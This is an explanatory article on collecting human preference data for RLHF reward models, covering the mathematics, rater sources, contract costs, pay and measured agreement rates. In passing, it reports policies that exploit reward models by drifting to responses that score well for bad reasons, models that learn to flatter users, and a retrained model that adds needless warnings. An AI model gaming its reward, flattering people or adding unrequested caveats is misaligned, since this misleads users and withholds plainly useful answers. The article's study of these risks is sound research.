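# Collecting expert ratings and user feedback for RLHF: how much data a reward model needs and what slows its collection

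## How human judgments become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers of language models use it for qualities such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare the language model's responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers applied RLHF early on to control problems and later to summarizing text, and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

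Ouyang and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard recipe for RLHF in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The recipe requires human judgments, which cost money and take time to collect, and the number a project needs depends on how each step uses them.

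### From responses to comparisons

The process starts with a language model that can already answer questions. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model only continues the text it is given. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, shows a large model of this kind completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers therefore first train the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the RLHF term for the language model being trained against the reward model.

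The policy writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person says which is better. This judgment, called a comparison, is the usual unit of RLHF data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. One model answered a question about who the South African president was with "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The reward model is trained only on the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so it gets no direct information about whether the rater chose that answer for its correctness, length or caution.

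People find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one, which is the main reason for collecting comparisons. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces record more than which response the rater chose. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale of how strongly the rater preferred one response, but reduced it to a yes-or-no signal before training. To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, but those 36 carry less information than 36 separate comparisons because they share one rater, one prompt and the same nine responses.

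The usefulness of a comparison also depends on which model wrote the responses. On-policy data are judgments of responses written by the model being trained, or by a recent version of it. Because models write differently, comparisons of another model's responses are a weaker guide to judging the responses this one will produce. Comparisons therefore lose value as the model changes, and a batch that arrives after a large change may be worth less than the team paid for it.

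### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to give any response a score that stands in for human approval. Builders usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, through a logistic curve:

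P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves these chances unchanged because only the difference between the scores matters.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

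loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a 69% predicted chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training raises A's score and lowers B's slightly. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. The gradient on each score is also larger when the rater chooses B, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. After the rater chooses B, a step of half the gradient's size would leave A at about 0.86 and B at about 0.74, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A would fall to 53%.

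Each training step adjusts the network's parameters, so it changes the scores of similar responses as well as the two being compared. A limited number of comparisons can therefore train the model to score responses that nobody has judged, but mistaken judgments affect those scores too.

If a hundred people judged this pair and 69 of them chose A, the pushes would cancel out (69 × 0.31 equals 31 × 0.69) and leave the scores unchanged. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how divided the raters are. A narrow gap can mean that everyone finds the responses about equally good, or that two camps hold strong and opposite views, and the model cannot distinguish these cases. Rater agreement is how often two people judging the same pair choose the same response, which would be 57% for this pair. Some of the 31 people who chose B may really prefer it. Others may have misread a response or clicked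 in haste, and their answers are label noise, meaning recorded judgments that differ from what the rater, or a careful majority of raters, would hold on reflection.

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies his book, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. For example, the model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes further and treats a reward model as something to optimize against, not as an accurate picture of human values. A reward model pools many people's choices into one number, and the mathematics of rewards does not allow for the way preferences drift over time.

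To check the fit, builders hold some comparisons out of training. Reward model accuracy is the share of these comparisons on which the model scores the response people preferred higher than the other. Guessing gets 50%. On the pair above, even a perfect model would match only 69% of individual choices, so 100% is not a realistic target. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls accuracy a "proxy for a proxy", since it measures how well the model predicts choices, while the developers' goal is a better policy.

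### Training the policy against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy. The cycle of writing, scoring and updating repeats without human input. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in 60 rounds of 1,024 responses each, so the reward model scored about 61,000 responses in one run.

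A reward model is most reliable on responses like those that people compared. Left free, the policy tends to drift towards unfamiliar responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers usually hold it near its starting point with a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's behavior has moved from where it started. To calculate it, one takes responses from the trained policy, works out for each how many times likelier the policy is to write it than the starting model was, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. Training then aims for the highest value of

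average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is a number that the developers choose. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has become ten times likelier to write incurs a penalty of 0.23 points, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home and gives up some reward.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is common, but Yin and colleagues set β to zero and kept only PPO's limit on each update. It is meant to limit overoptimization, which is training against a reward model past the point where its scores still track real quality. Finding that point with human raters would mean paying for new judgments throughout training. To measure "true" scores cheaply, experimenters often replace the raters with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores stand in for human judgments.

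### Three sources of judgment

Comparisons come from paid general annotators, domain experts and users of a live product. Someone might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

A general annotator, often working through a data vendor, knows the developer's written instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT included pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. An annotator who has learned such instructions can apply them consistently to prompts on any subject, which a visiting specialist or a user is unlikely to do. Annotators can also judge whether a lay reader would follow an explanation, but they are poorly qualified to judge whether specialist content, such as pharmacology, is correct.

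Expert judgment adds most when a non-expert could not tell a wrong response from a right one. For example, a pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and will notice when a fluent response leaves this out. Expertise adds less when raters are judging tone or clarity, and a specialist may favor a response that a patient could not follow.

Users know things that don't appear in the conversation. A user may have a kidney condition she didn't mention, or may have stopped reading after the second paragraph, and only she finds out whether the advice helped. Products collect some of this information through user signals, which are actions read as approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs up, a heart reaction or continuing to chat. Some products also ask users to choose between responses. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT showed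 him two responses so similar in content that his choice would have revealed very little.

Users often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, and they may reward one that agrees with them. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of teaching the model to flatter. Researchers who want to work with users' conversations may also need approval from a board that reviews the ethics of research on people, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States.

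More judgments from one of these groups do not necessarily make up for a lack of judgments from another. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels people give at work carry over to end users at all.

### Where human judgments still matter

As of 2026, developers train many skills without asking a person to judge each response. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can check the final answer or run the tests, and the result serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on such training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible because a program is cheap, consistent and hard to influence with flattery, but it concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that even for tasks a program can't check, the default has become AI feedback, in which an AI model judges responses in place of a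 person, although leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that training only on automatically checked problems misses gains in open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward. The copy trained on mathematics prompts with an automatic checker scored 79.8% on a standard mathematics test, and the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 79.2%. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, they scored 29.9% and 61.2% respectively. When the reward model replaced the checker on the mathematics prompts, the conversation score rose by only 4.4 points, so the gain also depended on prompts that left room for better and worse answers. An AI judge did the grading, and the reward model already existed. The experiment therefore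 supports using a reward model for open-ended work, but it does not show how many new human comparisons to collect.

An AI model can apply written criteria at scale in place of human raters, but the criteria miss some of what people prefer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. It compared a model trained on the texts and the recorded preferences with models that saw only the results of programs and written criteria. In creative writing and peer review, the criteria missed 34% to 39% of the preference that the model trained on the texts could predict. The shortfall reached 28% on some coding tasks and 26% on some mathematics tasks. Checks of correctness were barely better than chance at predicting which mathematics answers people accepted on a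 question-and-answer site.

The percentages may not carry over to ratings of chatbot responses, because they come from votes, prizes and editorial decisions about existing texts, but the pattern across groups is still useful for planning. Choices by expert judges and editors were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest, which suggests that a rubric will more readily replace an expert's selections than a large user base's reactions.

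A shortage of human judgments therefore does the most harm in tasks such as advice, explanation and creative writing. A team training a model on arithmetic can generate more problems and check the answers with a program, but a team training a model to give advice cannot. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward model's biases, such as favoring long answers, are harder to detect when there is no correct answer to compare against. For these tasks, the team needs human judgments both to train the reward model and to check whether it can be trusted.

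## Collecting ratings from experts and paid annotators

Developers usually buy human judgments from data vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit raters and manage their work. Few details of these purchases are public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data, and the HelpSteer papers describe many of the practical steps.

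### Prompts, raters and instructions

*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides preference data collection into four steps: gathering prompts, generating responses, filtering them and having people label the rest. Filtering comes before labeling so that people spend less time on pairs of little value.

The prompts determine which subjects the reward model learns about. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations and sampled them by topic, complexity or language. They told raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Raters would therefore have skipped the ibuprofen question, and a team building a medical assistant would have to collect comparisons for such questions itself.

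NVIDIA's vendors required annotators to have a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Credentials don't guarantee careful annotation, so some projects also test candidates. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 expert-level tasks, gave its experts a subject exam and then a trial under the project's real instructions, and a senior annotator reviewed the trial. *ProfBench* (2025), a smaller set of professional tasks, also tested candidates, and it limited each person to five tasks to keep the prompts varied.

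General raters are much quicker to find than experts. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Having three crowdworkers label an example cost £0.41. Labeling sentiment is easier than comparing two long answers, so these figures are a lower bound for RLHF.

Written instructions define "better" for raters. NVIDIA's raters scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before stating a preference. They could search the web but not use AI tools. On code, they also had to consider whether the response had enough comments and followed good style. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones.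 Guessing gets 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their raters rewarded style, while the test measures only correctness. A team that cares mainly about working code should say so in its instructions.

Experts may also need to know which faults to ignore. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, reports that labels improved when its organizers asked experts to focus on major errors and omissions.

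### Piloting

A pilot lets a team find out what raters notice before designing the rating form. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) first asked three annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in 100 responses and to explain each choice in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, which became checkboxes for four new annotators.

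Pilots can also expose instructions that people don't follow. For a companion dataset described in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked one group of annotators to write feedback on responses and another to edit the responses accordingly. Many early editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed, so annotators had to redo the work. The bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened them by an average of 33. The researchers attribute this to deleting text being easier than writing it. They used 3,274 responses with both a bad and a good edit to train a model to tell the two apart. Comparing a small first batch of edits with the feedback would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

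### The six-week contract

Lambert writes that a typical contract for preference data lasts six weeks and that a small one costs about $500,000. After the buyer and vendor agree on the instructions, the vendor delivers a batch every week. They use the first weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of these early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model.

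The buyer therefore needs its training code and tests in place before the first delivery. The team has about a week to train on each batch, test the result and tell the vendor what to change. Lambert warns that a first-time buyer may not manage this. If it doesn't, it will still be paying in the last weeks for comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in.

Postponing the work is also difficult. Buyers have to book specialists in high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their workers the way AI labs schedule computing clusters. If a team decides in the second week to wait for its next model, the raters may not be available later. Vendors also tend to favor large or prestigious customers, so newcomers may have to wait. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal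 or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid releasing the data openly. This is one practitioner's account of a market where demand exceeds supply, and he expects the process to become more automated.

Buyers discard individual comparisons as well as whole batches. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if any rater found neither response valid. They kept the three judgments closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They included pairs that averaged to a tie in the public dataset but did not train on them. Each usable comparison therefore required at least three judgments.

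### How to ask

Raters spend much of their time reading, so the same form of question can take very different amounts of time. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) recorded 21 evaluators, who took just under a minute to make a simple categorical judgment. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that practicing lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed about seven minutes because they had to read a source document, a difficult question and two long responses.

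A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, and less if the answer was easy to predict. A graded preference, such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, has six possible answers and can carry up to 2.6 bits, though the rater reads the same text. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether strength of preference helps a reward model. One variant of its method, which infers strength from how far raters agree, matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a standard test with about 30% fewer pairs. However, every pair in that dataset had four judgments, so needing fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer rater hours. Response time, which can be recorded without extra work, was a poor guide to strength.

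Grades can also depend on how the raters were trained. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI mostly answered "better", while the answers from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer answers, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier. A buyer who uses two vendors should have both grade the same pairs of responses before treating their grades as equivalent.

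Scoring each response from 1 to 5 can show that two responses are both bad, which comparing them cannot, but raters first have to learn what each score means. The evidence on which method is faster is mixed, and it comes from studies of pictures, not chatbot responses. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparison. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving from comparisons on a simpler task, and suggests that they save more time when a task needs more thought.

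Scoring responses takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Ten responses need 10 scores but 45 comparisons. The 15 experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), who also judged paintings, spent roughly 7 hours on ratings and 108 on comparisons, although most of them took less than half a minute per comparison. A team can collect both ratings and comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on preferences, and got its best result by combining the two.

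With a rubric, the rater checks a response against a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against pairwise comparisons on 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged it, alternating methods from task to task. A rubric score took a median of 4.73 minutes, so judging three pieces of work took about 14 minutes by rubric, while comparing each pair took about 6 minutes. Comparisons favored the work of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time.

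Those results partly reflect length, because the better work was usually longer. When the researchers reversed which piece was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Lawyers may favor long documents for poor reasons, or a thorough analysis may need more words. The rubrics were also written before the responses, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ended in ties. Spangher and colleagues found experts' choices relatively easy to put into words, but criteria written in advance can evidently miss much of what separates two competent answers.

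Rubrics remain useful when a team has to explain a score or find out which part of a response failed, but they take a long time to write. *ProfBench* asked its professionals for 15 to 60 criteria per task, and each task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and scoring responses.

Written feedback and corrections carry the most information, and the time they take depends heavily on when raters give them. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators who went back over their decisions and explained them aloud took about five minutes per item, five times as long as the original judgment. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark passages and tick reasons as part of the comparison. The full task took 455 seconds, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that raters should be asked for reasons while the text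 is fresh in their minds.

The extra 36 seconds were worthwhile in that experiment. An AI model rewrote each passage that an annotator disliked, which produced pairs of a worse and a better response. A small model trained on these pairs reached an Elo score (a rating calculated from wins and losses) of 1634 with human judges, compared with 1465 for a model trained on plain choices. A model trained on only as many rewritten pairs as there were plain choices still scored 1620, so clearer contrasts mattered more than the larger number of pairs. Only four people judged the results, on 40 prompts, and the uncertainty range for the main gap was 4 to 247 points. The researchers trained the policy directly on the pairs, so they did not test whether a reward model would benefit equally.

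### When judgments go stale

Comparisons of an old model's responses become less useful as the policy changes, and buying more of them does not make up for this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model cannot fit human preferences perfectly everywhere, so its scores are fitted to the kind of responses that people judged. The changed policy's responses would need a different fit. Even an unlimited number of the old comparisons may therefore fail to lead to the best policy.

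Suppose a model often invents references, and raters mark it down for this. After training, it stops inventing them but adds needless warnings to its answers. The comparisons collected before training contain few examples of such warnings, so the reward model has little basis for penalizing them. Asking people to rate the new responses would help, but *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) notes that collecting human judgments repeatedly during training is often impractical.

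If a team retrains its model three weeks into a six-week collection contract, half of the comparisons will concern a model it no longer uses. The team can keep the same model throughout, which gives a consistent dataset about an aging model. Or it can give the vendor each new version as it becomes ready, so that each batch of comparisons helps train the model that raters judge in the next batch. The second approach requires the team to keep new versions running for raters while it trains. Lambert points to Llama 2, for which Meta collected preference data in 14 stages.

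Older or borrowed comparisons can still be useful. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, none of them from the Llama family. But when Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on the English part of the data to improve Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. They did not compare this with an equal number of judgments of Llama's own responses, so we don't know how much fresh data would have helped. Prompts, instructions and trained raters remain useful when the model changes, so a team can prepare them early and generate the responses as late as possible.

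### Expert collections and their cost

The best-documented collections of expert ratings differ greatly in size because they served different purposes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with clinicians on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI.

| Collection | Raters | Judgments | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
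| HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues | More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions | 40,476 pairs, with three to five judgments each | Not given | Not given |
| Mental health work by OpenAI | More than 170 clinicians | More than 1,800 responses reviewed | A few months | Not given |
| Legal work, by Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores | 242 hours | About $48,500 in estimated value |
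| *ProfBench* | 38 professionals | 80 tasks with rubrics and scored responses | 10 to 20 hours per task | Not given |

OpenAI's 170 clinicians reviewed few responses for such a large group, about 11 each if they had shared the work equally. Some also wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of different models or advised on the general approach. Outside experts checked the company's definitions of good and bad behavior, and OpenAI then used automatic tests to score the model on thousands of difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. So most of the clinicians' effort went into setting and checking a standard, which takes far fewer judgments than training a reward model from scratch.

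Yang and colleagues' $48,500 is an estimate of the value of the lawyers' time, since some of them volunteered through their firms. The estimate uses a rate of $1,000 an hour for the volunteers and $125 for lawyers recruited through a data company. These figures imply that the volunteers gave about 21 of the 242 hours but accounted for more than two-fifths of the value. The source of the experts can therefore affect the budget more than the form of question does.

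A planner can make a rough estimate of the cost of rater time:

cost per usable comparison = hourly rate × hours per judgment × raters per pair ÷ share of pairs kept

At $125 an hour, a comparison that takes 1.92 minutes costs $4. With three raters per pair and 80% of pairs kept, a usable comparison costs $15, so $500,000 buys about 33,000. *Multimodal RewardBench* offered its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, a seven-minute comparison costs about $29 and a usable one about $109, so the same budget buys about 4,600. These figures exclude vendor fees. The average time from a pilot is a better basis for a budget than the median, because a few slow judgments can add many hours.

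### Do expert labels make better reward models?

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. If so, training a strong reward model further on cheap, non-expert labels could make it worse. The argument applies less to matters of taste, where there may be no correct answer that would show the reward model to be more accurate than the rater.

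HelpSteer3-Preference offers some indirect evidence on whether expert ratings reduce the data a reward model needs. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on 4,918 science comparisons from raters with relevant degrees and another on 18,638 general comparisons. The specialist model scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which includes pairs differing by as little as one wrong word, and the general model scored 77.1%. On JudgeBench, the specialist model scored 68.9% and the general model 69.7%. Overall, the specialist model performed about as well with roughly a quarter of the data. Expertise is only one possible explanation, because the prompts also differed and the last 13,000 general comparisons may have added little.

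A direct test would have experts and general raters judge the same pairs, then train one reward model on each set of labels. MultiPref, the dataset used in the *ResponseRank* experiments, would suit this test because workers with different levels of expertise judged each of its pairs. A team can run a smaller version during its pilot. If the two groups mostly agree on a few hundred pairs, the cheaper group can label most of the data, and the experts can handle the kinds of prompt on which the groups differ.

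### Pay, supply and working conditions

Pay for this work varies widely, even among people with similar qualifications. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two law graduates with master's degrees $15 an hour through a Chinese data service, and undergraduates $7. Nieman Lab interviewed an American journalist who was earning about $35 an hour on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. 10x Team's advertisement *Journalist* (June 2026) offered experienced journalists in Europe €75 to €130 an hour. An advertised rate does not show what people earn, particularly if the work is irregular.

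Piecework pays the least. AFP reported that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours, and that workers had sued Scale AI over unpaid wages and their status as contractors. Scale AI also supplied most of the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues say the company bases pay on skill and local living costs, but they don't report how much it pays.

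Buyers have to book experts early, partly because experts have limited hours. The 10x Team advertisement was for 8 to 20 hours of work a week alongside a main job. A collection that needs 1,000 expert hours in six weeks would require about 9 people working 20 hours a week, or 21 people working 8. They would all have to pass the entry tests before the first batch.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes data workers' conditions in the United States, based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews. The workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. A union survey may attract workers with complaints, and these workers did many kinds of data work besides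 comparing chatbot responses.

In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. The report did not measure errors, but raters without enough time to finish reading two long responses would probably compare them by features visible at a glance, such as length or formatting. The reward model would then learn to score responses on those features.

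Buyers can reduce this risk by agreeing in the contract to pay for training and waiting time, and by basing time allowances on the pilot rather than the vendor's estimate. They can also build checks into the task. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* required its experts to look at each pair for at least 10 seconds and showed every expert 30 pairs twice to see whether their answers changed. Repeated pairs take up paid time, but they let a buyer spot careless work in the first week's batch, while the vendor can still retrain or replace the rater.

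## What disagreement between raters costs

In the best-known early RLHF datasets, two people judging the same pair of responses disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Disagreement raises the number of judgments a project needs. The size of the increase and what the team should do about the disagreement depend on why the raters disagreed.

### Mistakes, close pairs and different preferences

Some disagreement is label noise from mistaken or careless answers. When repeated pairs or other checks show that a rater is careless, the team should delete that rater's labels, because they don't reflect anyone's preferences.

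In other pairs, the two responses are nearly equal in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two summaries of a post about a road trip that split 22 votes evenly, and another pair on which all 22 votes went the same way. The even split is useful because it means the reward model should give the two summaries similar scores. A team should keep such pairs and let raters answer "slightly better" or call a tie. If a pilot produces too many of these pairs, the team can pair responses that differ more.

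Unclear prompts make borderline responses harder to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026) studied a medical test in which physicians decide whether responses meet written criteria. The physicians agreed on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer prompts would help only a little, however, because these flaws explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

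Raters may also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disputed pairs from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets by cause. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in a response, which some raters missed or took less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

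Experts can differ just as sharply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages, after a 90-minute session on how to use the scales. One item was how clear a response was about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 on this item, reserving high marks for those that reminded the user they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

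Deleting these disputed pairs would be a mistake. The reward model would still have to score responses with and without a disclaimer, but it would have no examples of the dispute to learn from. The policy would then learn to add or omit disclaimers without anyone having decided which it should do. Taking a majority vote also hides the dispute. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes favored one response in a disputed pair about as strongly as in a pair on which raters agreed.

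If the product needs a single behavior, the developer should choose it and write it into the instructions. If both preferences are legitimate, the team should recruit raters who reflect the intended users and store every vote with an anonymous rater number. It can then train a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues built one that was as accurate as an ordinary reward model and better at detecting disputed pairs. Its detection was still far from reliable, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

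### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is rater agreement with no correction for luck. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs:

| | Second rater chose A | Second rater chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater chose A | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| First rater chose B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They agree on 37 + 36 = 73 pairs, so raw agreement is 73%. Some of that is luck. Raters who chose at random, but picked A and B as often as these two did, would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

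kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For graded answers, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle any number of raters.

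Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review clinical evidence, points out that this happens when most answers are the same. In the HealthBench data, physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. But 77% of their answers were "met", and two physicians answering at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36. A team should report raw agreement, kappa, and how often raters gave each answer.

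### Published agreement rates

Raw agreement among general annotators is often a little above 70%. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time.

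The table also includes two studies that used other kinds of task. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked crowdworkers to assess how well AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked two experts narrower questions, such as how much a response soothes a distressed user. The intraclass correlation (ICC) in the psychiatrists' row is the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses.

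| Source | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors | Ranking responses to general instructions | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors | Same | 77.3% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Paid labelers | Comparing summaries | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Same | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref annotators | Comparing chatbot responses | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
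| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 annotators | Scoring chatbot responses | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference annotators | Comparing chatbot responses | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | 468 crowdworkers | Assessing support for users' control | Alpha 0.32, each worker against the others' average |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Checking medical responses against criteria | 77.5% |
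| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Rating mental health responses on eight scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | Rating how far responses soothe, or reframe a problem | Weighted kappa 0.80 and 0.69 |

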